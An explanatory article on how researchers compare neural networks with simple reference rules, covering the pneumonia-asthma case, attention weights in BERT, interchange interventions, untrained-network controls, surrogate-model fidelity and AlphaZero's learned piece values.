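# Comparing a neural network's learned weights with simple rules: how it is done and when it misleads

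## What is compared, and what a match could mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. People can rarely tell what the network does by looking at these numbers. One way around this is to compare the network with something simple enough to read, such as a one-line rule, a textbook formula or a small model, and check whether the two agree. Researchers have done this since the late 1980s. It is hard to know what an agreement establishes, as a medical project from the mid-1990s illustrates.

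*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset the gap was only about 0.02.

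The team also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a retelling for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it over and judged that it was probably a true pattern in the data.

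Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care there was good enough to bring their death rate below the average. Caruana (2017), in a keynote talk, added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. So the rule described the records correctly, but it was dangerous because the model was meant to help decide who should get hospital care, and asthmatics had a low death rate largely because they had been getting it.

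Caruana and colleagues then reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In the 2017 talk, the word is "probably" instead of "certainly", which seems closer to what the evidence supports. Their reason was that the pattern was in the records, and using it would make predictions on those records more accurate. This reasoning doesn't use the network's weights, or even its predictions for asthmatic patients. A network could have learned the pattern for only some patients, or spread it over related entries such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the records also contained.

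Other models gave the inference some support. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found the same pattern along with two suspiciously similar ones (chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk). The networks therefore probably had the pattern too, but this evidence is indirect because it comes from other models.

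The team decided not to use the networks on patients and went ahead with logistic regression. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as dropping the asthma entry or retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home. With logistic regression, a person could look up the weight on asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive, whereas the networks had no single number to correct.

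### Weights and attention weights

To see why, it helps to know how a network computes. It consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the sum that a unit computes:

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} a_j + \theta_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the signal from unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $\theta_i$ is unit $i$'s bias, a constant it adds for every input. Unit $i$ then passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that squashes it to between 0 and 1, and outputs the result.

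Craven's smallest example has one unit and five yes/no inputs, coded as 1 and 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit is on when the sum is above 0. With only the first two inputs on, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the unit is on. If the fifth input is also on, the sum is −3 and the unit is off. Working through the combinations gives the complete rule that the unit is on exactly when the first input is on and at least two of these conditions hold: the second input is on, the third is on, the fifth is off.

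A person can turn the weights of a single unit into an exact rule. Whole networks are much harder, which is why rule extraction became a research field of its own. Craven gives several reasons for the difficulty. A typical network of the time already had hundreds or thousands of weights. Hidden units between input and output combine inputs, so the effect of one input can depend on the values of others. And a feature that means something to a doctor may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units, each of which takes part in several such patterns.

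The transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds a second kind of number that people also call a weight. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe the mechanism. For each position in a text the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of each position it can draw on and scales the result, which gives one score per position. It converts the scores into attention weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

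$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax step raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network computes scores and attention weights anew for each sentence, so it doesn't store these three numbers. Training determines the entries of the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and these entries are weights in the ordinary sense. Vaswani and colleagues used eight sets of these matrices in parallel in each attention layer. Each set, together with the attention computed from it, is called an attention head.

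### Two senses of "attends to"

When people say that a model "attends to" a word, they may mean that the word receives large attention weights, or that changing the word would change the model's output. Vaswani and colleagues were referring to the attention weights when they suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". They inspected where the heads' attention fell and saw patterns that seemed related to sentence structure.

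The two senses can differ even in the three-position example. Let the values be single numbers, 0, 10 and 10. The result is 0.67 × 0 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.09 × 10, or about 3.3. The first position gets two thirds of the attention but adds nothing to the sum, and most of the sum comes from the second. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a further problem, which comes from softmax. The attention weights must add up to one, so a head cannot lower them all, even where no word deserves much attention. Scores of −5, −5 and −5 give each position a third, just as scores of 5, 5 and 5 would, so a large attention weight may only mean that the other positions scored lower.

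Finding out what an output depends on takes an experiment, and the experiment works for any network, with or without attention. For the pneumonia network it would go like this: take a patient's record, switch the asthma entry from "no" to "yes", leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted risk falls. Repeated over many patients, this would have tested the team's inference on the network itself, without anyone reading a weight. (It could still miss a pattern that the network had spread over the other entries.)

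### Reference rules, surrogate models and controls

The asthma rule from the 1990s was a reference rule, a simple, readable statement to compare the network with. It came from patient records, so it was not evidence about the network itself. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the network's outputs and read in the network's place. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used this method on newer networks trained on the pneumonia data. They ran patients through a network, recorded its scores, and fitted to those scores a model that adds up one curve per input. Because the model is fitted to the network's scores, what it contains about asthma is evidence about the network.

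The strength of that evidence depends partly on fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on a given set of inputs. Craven measures it as the percentage of held-out examples on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer. Tan and colleagues, whose networks output scores, use the typical gap between the network's score and the surrogate's. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate has to repeat the network's mistakes, such as wrongly rating an asthmatic as low-risk. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used. The pneumonia records covered only adults, so high fidelity on them would be little evidence of how the two models compare on children.

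A match also needs a control, a comparison that should fail if the match is real. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI models, describes two that apply directly here. One repeats the test after randomising the network's weights, and the other repeats it on a network trained with shuffled labels. If switching the asthma entry lowered the predicted risk just as much in a network trained on shuffled patient outcomes, the drop would have nothing to do with how asthmatic patients actually fared.

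### Three kinds of match

A network can agree with a reference rule on every input and still compute its answers differently. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers and outputs x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, then z. Correct outputs cannot show whether it does, because every order of adding gives the same total.

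There are three things one could compare here:

- **Outputs.** The network gives the same answers as the rule.
- **Weights or internal parts.** Something in the network corresponds to a step in the rule, for instance a unit that holds x + y.
- **Responses to interventions.** An intervention changes a part of the network, and the output then changes as the rule predicts.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the asthma inference rested on none of these. Most published checks on surrogate models concern the first, whether the surrogate's outputs match the network's. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 publications proposing ways to measure this, but only three on whether the two models reach their outputs on similar grounds.

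Two small hypothetical networks both compute x + y + z. Network A has a hidden unit that holds x + y, and its output unit adds z. Network B has a hidden unit that holds y + z, and its output unit adds x. Network B also has a second hidden unit that holds x + y, but its connection to the output has a weight of 0. The outputs of both networks match the rule for every input, and inspecting their hidden units will reveal one that holds x + y in each.

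Suppose we now run each network on (1, 2, 3) but set the x + y unit to 10, its value when the input is (4, 6, 9). The rule predicts 10 + 3 = 13, and Network A gives 13. Network B still gives 6, because nothing downstream uses that unit. Geiger and colleagues construct a network with the same kind of flaw to argue against relying on probes. These are small models trained to read information out of a network's internal signals, and they can find information that the network never uses.

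Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. In their example the replacement comes from (4, 5, 6), so the rule predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. That pair of inputs would be a poor test on its own. Swapping Network B's y + z unit instead gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12, and a network that adds x and z first would give 4 + 6 + 2, which is 12 again. Each number in the second input is larger by 3, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A researcher who had picked the wrong unit would still get the predicted answer and count it as a success. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the three orders give 13, 16 and 15. Geiger and colleagues' criterion avoids the problem because it requires agreement for every pair of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a graded version, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of pairs that agree.

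Requiring identical weights, however, would be too strict. If Network A's hidden unit held 2(x + y) and its outgoing weight were ½ instead of 1, the weights would be different but every output would be the same. The swap would still give 13, because the unit would hold 20, half of that is 10, and 10 + 3 = 13. A mismatch between weights is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently, unless the comparison allows for such rescaling.

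Researchers don't know beforehand which order of addition to test for in a trained network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) considers five hypotheses about GPT-2 small, an early language model that was trained for the study to add three numbers between 1 and 10. A given layer might hold the three numbers separately, have any one of the three possible pairs already summed, or hold the total. All five hypotheses predict the same answers, so only tests inside the network can tell them apart.

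## Choosing the rule and the control comparisons

Anyone who compares a network with a rule has to choose the rule and a baseline for judging the match. The candidate rules are easy to list for a network that adds three numbers. Language tasks have many more, and trivial rules often give the right answer, so part of a network can agree with a sophisticated rule most of the time without computing anything sophisticated. An early study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a useful example. BERT is long out of date, but researchers still pick out attention heads in much the same way.

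In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined whether some of BERT's attention heads had come to follow grammar, even though BERT was trained without grammatical labels. The version they studied had 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 in total. It had learned from 3.3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English, partly by guessing hidden words.

### Grammar against word position

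The reference rules came from dependency grammar, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "she ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "apple". Clark and colleagues took Wall Street Journal sentences that came with such links and treated each attention head as a predictor:

1. Run a sentence through BERT and record the head's attention weights from each word to every other word.
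2. Where BERT splits a word into pieces (about 8% of words), add up the attention going to the pieces and average the attention coming from them.
3. Take the word that receives the most attention as the head's prediction.
4. Count how often the prediction is the word at the other end of the grammatical link.

They tried both directions, from "apple" to "ate" and from "ate" to "apple". The method involves no fitting, so a good score can't come from a second model that learned the grammar itself.

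The accuracy means little without a comparison, because much of English grammar can be inferred from word order. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word at a certain distance. They chose the best offset separately for each relation, so the rule was also fitted to the data. For direct objects the best offset was −2, or two words to the left, which works for "ate the apple" but wrongly picks "very" in "ate a very ripe apple". The last column below, calculated from their accuracies, shows how much the head reduces errors compared with the rule.

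| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct object ("apple" in "ate the apple") | 86.8% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Determiner ("the" in "the apple") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 88% |
| Verb particle ("up" in "gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% | 90% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% | 24% |
| Adjective | 75.6% | 68.3% | 23% |
| Noun modifier ("oil" in "oil prices") | 70.4% | 70.2% | 1% |
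| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% | 11% |

For direct objects, the head is right more than twice as often as the best fixed offset, so it must respond to something besides distance. For noun modifiers, always picking the next word does as well as the head, whose 70% accuracy would look respectable without that comparison. Margins in percentage points can also mislead. The heads for particles and adjectives beat their rules by similar margins (7.7 and 7.3 points), but the particle head removes nearly all of its rule's errors, while the adjective head removes less than a quarter.

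Equal accuracy doesn't show that the noun-modifier head simply attends to the next word, since the head and the next-word rule could be right on different sentences. The same head is also the best one for passive auxiliaries ("was" in "was quickly eaten"), where it scores 82.5% against 40.5% for the rule, so it can't be attending to the next word every time. Comparing the two predictions word by word is a better test, especially where the next word is the wrong answer.

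Distance is also a sensible comparison for other methods. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted small models that reconstruct grammatical links from the internal signals of five language models. The share of links recovered fell steeply over the first few words of separation between the linked words, then levelled off. Distance and the variety of words that a relation depends on accounted for most of the differences between relations.

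No single head did well on grammar as a whole; the best reached 34.5%, against 26.3% for always picking the next word. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether heads parse whole sentences. They used a larger BERT with 384 heads and RoBERTa, a model with the same design but a longer training run. For each head, they computed the tree that joins all the words of a sentence with the greatest total attention, then compared it with a trivial tree in which each word links to its neighbour. The heads did only slightly better, even though their trees were built using the correct top word and the trivial ones were not.

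Several heads together may still contain more grammar than any one of them. Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads plus ready-made word vectors, and it found the right word 77% of the time. A classifier that used the same word vectors with distances between words in place of attention scored 58%, and one that used attention alone scored 61%. Because the classifiers learned from labelled sentences, only the gain from 58% to 77% is good evidence about BERT. Someone who compared the 77% with the next-word rule's 26% would credit BERT's attention with much that word vectors and distances already provide.

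The choice of comparison rule matters even more for coreference, which means working out which earlier phrase an expression such as "she" or "the company" refers to. Clark and colleagues found one head that picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier mention is correct 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word is correct 52% of the time. A hand-written system reaches 69% by trying an exact match first, then a match on the main word, then agreement in number, gender and person, and finally taking any mention.

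So the head is 38 points ahead of one simple rule and 4 points behind another. The last rule is the most informative comparison because it uses information that BERT could plausibly have learned, but the close scores don't establish that the head follows the same steps. Clark and colleagues thought the head might match synonyms, which none of the hand-written steps do, and it scored 58% on ordinary noun phrases, against 40% for main-word matching.

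### Picking the best of many heads

Clark and colleagues had 288 predictors for each relation, from 144 heads and two directions, and they reported the best one. Even if no head tracked a relation, the best of 288 would score above the average by luck. The size of that gap depends mostly on the number of examples.

In an extreme case, Htut and colleagues probably had only 27 examples of clausal subjects ("what she said" in "what she said surprised him"), since all seven accuracies they report are multiples of 1/27. The best head in BERT got 48.1%, or 13 of 27. After further training on a task about sentence meaning, the best head got 63.0%, or 17 of 27, a gain of only four examples. They took this gain, along with one on another long-distance relation, as a sign that the extra training helps with such relations.

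Suppose that each of 384 heads picked the right word 10% of the time, independently of the others. On 27 examples an average head would get 2.7 right, but the best would most likely get 8, or about 30%. That is already more than the 7 that the positional rule got in this study. With 1,000 examples the best head would get only about 13%. (Heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, so the real effect is probably somewhat smaller.)

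One remedy is to choose the head on half of the sentences and score it on the other half. Another is to run the same search on a control network, so that both best heads are chosen from the same number of candidates. Htut and colleagues did this with a BERT with random weights, and its best head correctly identified 6 of the 27 clausal subjects.

The 47-point margin on direct objects is too large to be luck for such a common relation, and Htut and colleagues found almost the same accuracies, 86.4% against 40.5%, with a different BERT and different text. But the 0.2-point margin on noun modifiers could easily be luck.

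### Whether attention explains the output

An attention head can beat every positional rule and still have little effect on the model's output. An early example is BERT's attention to separators, the special tokens that mark the end of each stretch of text in its input. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, although only about one token in 64 was a separator.

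Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to a separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In the direct-object head, for instance, most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. They also computed how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, the effect of attention to separators was very small, which fits their suggestion, though the test only covers small changes. If separators instead gathered information about the whole passage for other heads to use, attention *from* separators should spread over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to separators.

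Attention weights always add up to one, so a head can't turn itself off. If it gives all its attention to one token, its output is that token's value, which means the output is zero only if the value is zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves this for a single head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites several studies that found small values, both for BERT's separators and in newer models.

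In current language models, most of this idle attention goes to the first token of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that this happens even when training doesn't put a special token there. Such attention may not be idle in every model. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the first token in these models carries global information that affects the output.

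This affects the procedure above because Clark and colleagues ignored separators when they picked the most-attended word. A head could give 95% of its attention to the separator and 3% to the verb, and the verb would still count as its prediction. They say ignoring separators barely changed the accuracy of most heads, but anyone using the method should report how much attention the chosen word gets.

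Jain and Wallace (2019) began the broader dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They found that attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting a word.

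Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and changed the attention weights. In one film review, the original attention fell on "waste" (as in "what a waste of time") and the network gave a score of 0.01, which is clearly negative. They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. Changing the weights did have large effects in some cases, such as hospital notes with a diabetes diagnosis, where a word like "diabetic" determines the answer.

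Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the agreement was weak but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. These classifiers also reduce each text (179 tokens for an average film review) to one number, so many weightings would be expected to give the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

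Wiegreffe and Pinter also added controls that the first study lacked, including a network that had to attend equally to every word. On news articles, this network had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal network. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On diabetes notes, the scores were 0.706 and 0.775. Learned attention contributes little when equal attention performs about as well, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news data as a test case.

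Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to give the same predictions as the original with attention as different as possible. For film reviews, one such network had attention far from the original's and scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. However, the differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand. Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the attention weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal attention and 0.700 with attention from a network trained to differ. On anaemia, one of the four datasets, attention from the network trained to differ worked as well as the original.

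The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Learned attention contains information about which words matter, but it doesn't single out the words a particular prediction depends on. Clark and colleagues, responding to Jain and Wallace, said that their own aim was to find out what BERT had learned, and that a head that tracks a grammatical relation would be interesting even if some task made no use of it. This defence is fair as long as nobody reads their accuracies as evidence about BERT's outputs. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of over 150 BERT studies, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) described the matter as still under debate.

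By 2025 some researchers were presenting attention as a partial explanation and testing it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), about predicting which laws apply to a legal case, removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes. (For a test like this, removing as many other sentences is the natural control.)

Experiments from 2026 that directly changed the attention in language models found small effects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as linking verbs to their subjects. These heads had passed the kind of control described above, since they picked out the subject at least 10% more often than the best positional rule. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentences such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced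 the four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed". If the model relied on these heads, it should then give "made" a higher probability than "blooming" as the next word.

On their scale, 1 means that the model treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means that it treats "bed" as the subject. The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly preferred the true subject. They then repeated the intervention on random sets of four other heads. When they measured the effect with pairs of words like "made" and "blooming", the random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of simulations, too many to conclude that the subject heads are special. When they used the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations. The study covers 48 sentences and one small model. The model may get the same information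 by other routes, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in four models. This did not help overall and may have harmed one model. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers verified the increase only over a distance of five tokens, although they measured its effects at 40 to 90 tokens.

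### Untrained networks as controls

An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but has learned nothing, so if a rule matches both equally well, the match is little evidence about the effect of training. In the BERT studies, trained heads easily beat this control. For adjectives, the best head in the random BERT of Htut and colleagues scored 11%, a trivial fixed-offset rule 79% and the best trained head 84%. The trained head's margin was 73 points over the random network but only 5 over the fixed-offset rule. The untrained network can't replace that rule as a control because it doesn't test whether a head simply follows word position.

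Untrained networks matter more as a control when the method searches for a match. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked inside trained language models for the bigram rule, which predicts the next word from the current one alone. After "of", for instance, the rule gives "the" the same probability whatever came before "of". The full models use much more context.

Chang and Bergen kept a model's weights fixed and learned a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They adjusted the mask until the remaining subnetwork's predictions came close to the bigram probabilities, and in most runs they added a penalty for each weight kept. They then measured the correlation between the subnetwork's surprisals and the bigram rule's, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. In every trained model they found a subnetwork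 with a correlation above 0.95. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, a subnetwork with only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached 0.959.

The embeddings are the numbers that represent each token at the input, and a matching set at the output turns the final signals into predictions. Chang and Bergen left both out of the mask. For the controls they ran the search with no penalty on size:

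| Network searched | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Entirely random | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Trained embeddings, all layer weights masked out | 0.305 | 0.628 |

The search did as well with random layers as with trained ones, as long as the embeddings were trained. A successful search of this kind therefore does not show that training built the bigram rule into the layers. For Pythia 160M, the search could switch about 85 million weights on or off to match the bigram probabilities, which is enough freedom to build the rule from random layers. The trained embeddings are necessary but not enough on their own, since the correlation drops to 0.305 when the layers contribute nothing.

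The control doesn't rule out that trained models use something like the bigram rule. It also doesn't test small subnetworks, because these searches had no size penalty and typically kept around half of the weights. A different and harder test would be whether random layers with trained embeddings could reach 0.959 with 0.17% of the weights. Chang and Bergen found that entirely random networks do worse than trained ones at a given size, but that comparison changes both the embeddings and the layers.

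They also removed the small bigram subnetwork from the trained models, which made the models repeat a single common token. Removing equally many random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. So the trained models need the subnetwork's weights, though not necessarily for bigram predictions.

Chang and Bergen also searched for small subnetworks that imitate the full model, without using the bigram rule as a target. When they allowed very few weights, the resulting subnetwork resembled the bigram rule more than it resembled the full model. In Pythia 1B, it also shared about 15 times as many weights with the bigram subnetwork as expected by chance. I find this more persuasive than the original search, but the bigram rule may be the closest that so few weights can get to imitating the full model. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full models make bigram predictions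 as an intermediate step.

The results in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) make the success with random layers less surprising. Zhong and Andreas froze a transformer's layers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the output weights. With 1,024 numbers per token, these networks reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including ten-digit addition and checking whether parentheses balance, but accuracy on addition was 27% with 16 numbers per token. A wide random network computes so many different things that training the embeddings and output weights can pick out a useful one.

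Some of these networks also had attention patterns and circular arrangements of numbers in the embeddings that researchers had found in fully trained models. Finding such a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the layers learned it. On memorising arbitrary pairs, the networks with random layers got only 4.5% correct, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained network, so a match on memorised facts would be stronger evidence that the layers had learned them.

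Whether an untrained network passes a test depends on the test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined a popular method that splits a network's signals into features, describes each in words and scores how well the description predicts where the feature appears. The scores were similar for trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found features differently and clearly separated trained models from untrained ones. In two of three untrained models, none of 175 candidate features passed the threshold, and in the third, 11 did.

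A report of an untrained control should state which parts were random. An entirely random network controls for the design and the search, and a network with trained embeddings and random layers also controls for what the embeddings learned. Researchers can also shuffle a trained network's weights when testing language models that read weights, or substitute random features when testing interventions. With any control, the search should have the same number of tries and the same size limit in both networks.

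## Fitting a simple model to the network's outputs

Searching a network for attention heads or subnetworks requires access to its internals. A surrogate model needs only the network's outputs, so people can also use one on a network that they can run but not inspect. The procedure is much the same whatever kind of simple model they fit:

1. Choose a set of inputs, usually the network's training data or similar records.
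2. Run the network on each input and record its output. The correct answers play no part, even if the data include them.
3. Fit a simple model to those outputs, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions), an ordered list of if-then rules or a linear formula.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs kept out of the fitting.
5. Read the simple model and treat what it contains as a hypothesis about the network.

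For a tree, *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) writes the fitting step as

$$X,\; g(X) \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{A}\;} h_{\text{tree}}$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $g(X)$ the network's outputs, $\mathcal{A}$ the tree-fitting program and $h_{\text{tree}}$ the surrogate.

Craven developed TREPAN, an early program of this kind, with Jude Shavlik in the 1990s. According to *Concept Tree* (2019), TREPAN's trees matched the networks' outputs well and were more accurate on test data than trees fitted directly to the correct answers.

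The surrogate also needs a size limit. When *LIMEtree* (2020) let surrogate trees for an image classifier grow without one, their fidelity was perfect, because a large enough tree can have a separate endpoint for every data point, which makes it just a table of the network's outputs. Small trees, however, can have low fidelity. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, report that fitting a tree to an already trained network usually gives unsatisfactory fidelity. They add a penalty during training so that a small tree can approximate the resulting network. This helps people who are building a network, but not those who want to know what an existing one has learned.

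### Measuring fidelity

Craven's measure of fidelity, the share of matching answers, suits classification. For regression, where the output is a number, a common measure of how closely a surrogate $h$ reproduces a network $g$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(g(x_i) - h(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(g(x_i) - \bar{g}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the network's average output. $R^2$ is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average.

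Another option is to report the mean squared gap itself, as *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) does. In one of its tests, a network predicted cars' fuel economy with a mean squared error of 13.77, and the surrogate tree's mean squared gap from the network was 2.37. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 3.7 miles per gallon for the network and a typical gap of about 1.5 miles per gallon between the tree and the network.

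Unlike $R^2$, the classification measure can be high for a rule that ignores the inputs. Suppose a network outputs "yes" in 50 of 1,000 cases. A rule that always outputs "no" agrees with it in the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, although it gives no information about when the network outputs "yes". The table compares this rule with two other hypothetical surrogates.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Share of the network's 50 "yes" cases reproduced | F1 for "yes" |
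| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | 95.0% | 0% | 0 |
| "Yes" in 10 cases, all correct | 96.0% | 20% | 0.33 |
| "Yes" in 55 cases, 30 correct | 95.5% | 60% | 0.57 |

The second surrogate has the highest fidelity but misses 40 of the 50 cases. The third is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what triggers a "yes", but only the last two columns show this. A report of fidelity should include the score of the best constant answer, and preferably the agreement for each answer separately. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also build it so that its surrogate looks harmless. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, warn that simple approximations of complex models are often "unfaithful, incomplete or misleading".

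A surrogate can also have high fidelity without reproducing any of the network's mistakes. If a network gets 100 of 1,000 yes/no cases wrong, a surrogate that is always correct still has a fidelity of 90%. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore measures fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong, since people often want an explanation so they can find errors.

*NN2Rules* also includes a useful control, a tree fitted to the correct answers without using the network. If this tree agrees with the network as often as the surrogate does, the surrogate may contain only patterns that any reasonable model would learn from the data.

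Summarising a whole network is difficult, so some methods fit a new surrogate around each input instead. LIME is the best known. But *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) points out that a surrogate's fidelity near one input usually doesn't imply fidelity across all inputs.

### AlphaZero's piece values

Chess is a convenient test because it has a well-known reference rule. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to an eighteenth-century Italian school and lists later versions, which put the bishop as high as 3.5 and the queen as high as 10. A network's values can therefore differ somewhat from the beginner's values and still match convention.

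AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1, which is the expected result for the player to move. A separate search procedure uses both to choose moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search. They approximated its value with the formula

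$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\right)$$

Each $d$ is the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens that the player has, minus the opponent's number. Fitting sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function tanh maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1. If the pawn weight is 0.2, the other weights are in the conventional ratios and $b = 0$, an extra pawn gives a value of 0.20, an extra rook 0.76 and an extra queen 0.95. An extra queen and rook together give only 0.99, which makes sense because a player who is already winning gains little from more material.

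McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula on 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They used only positions where the two sides had different pieces. They minimised the average absolute gap between the formula's value and the network's, because minimising squared gaps gave piece weights that were systematically too low. They repeated the fit on copies of the network saved during a million training steps, and the piece values approached the conventional ones by about 128,000 steps. In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the team divided each weight by the pawn's and averaged the results over three training runs.

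Games between copies of the network saved at different points in training also provide some evidence. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, compared these games before seeing the other results. He thought that the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material and that the copy from step 32,000 had a solid one. The later copy won all 100 games between them.

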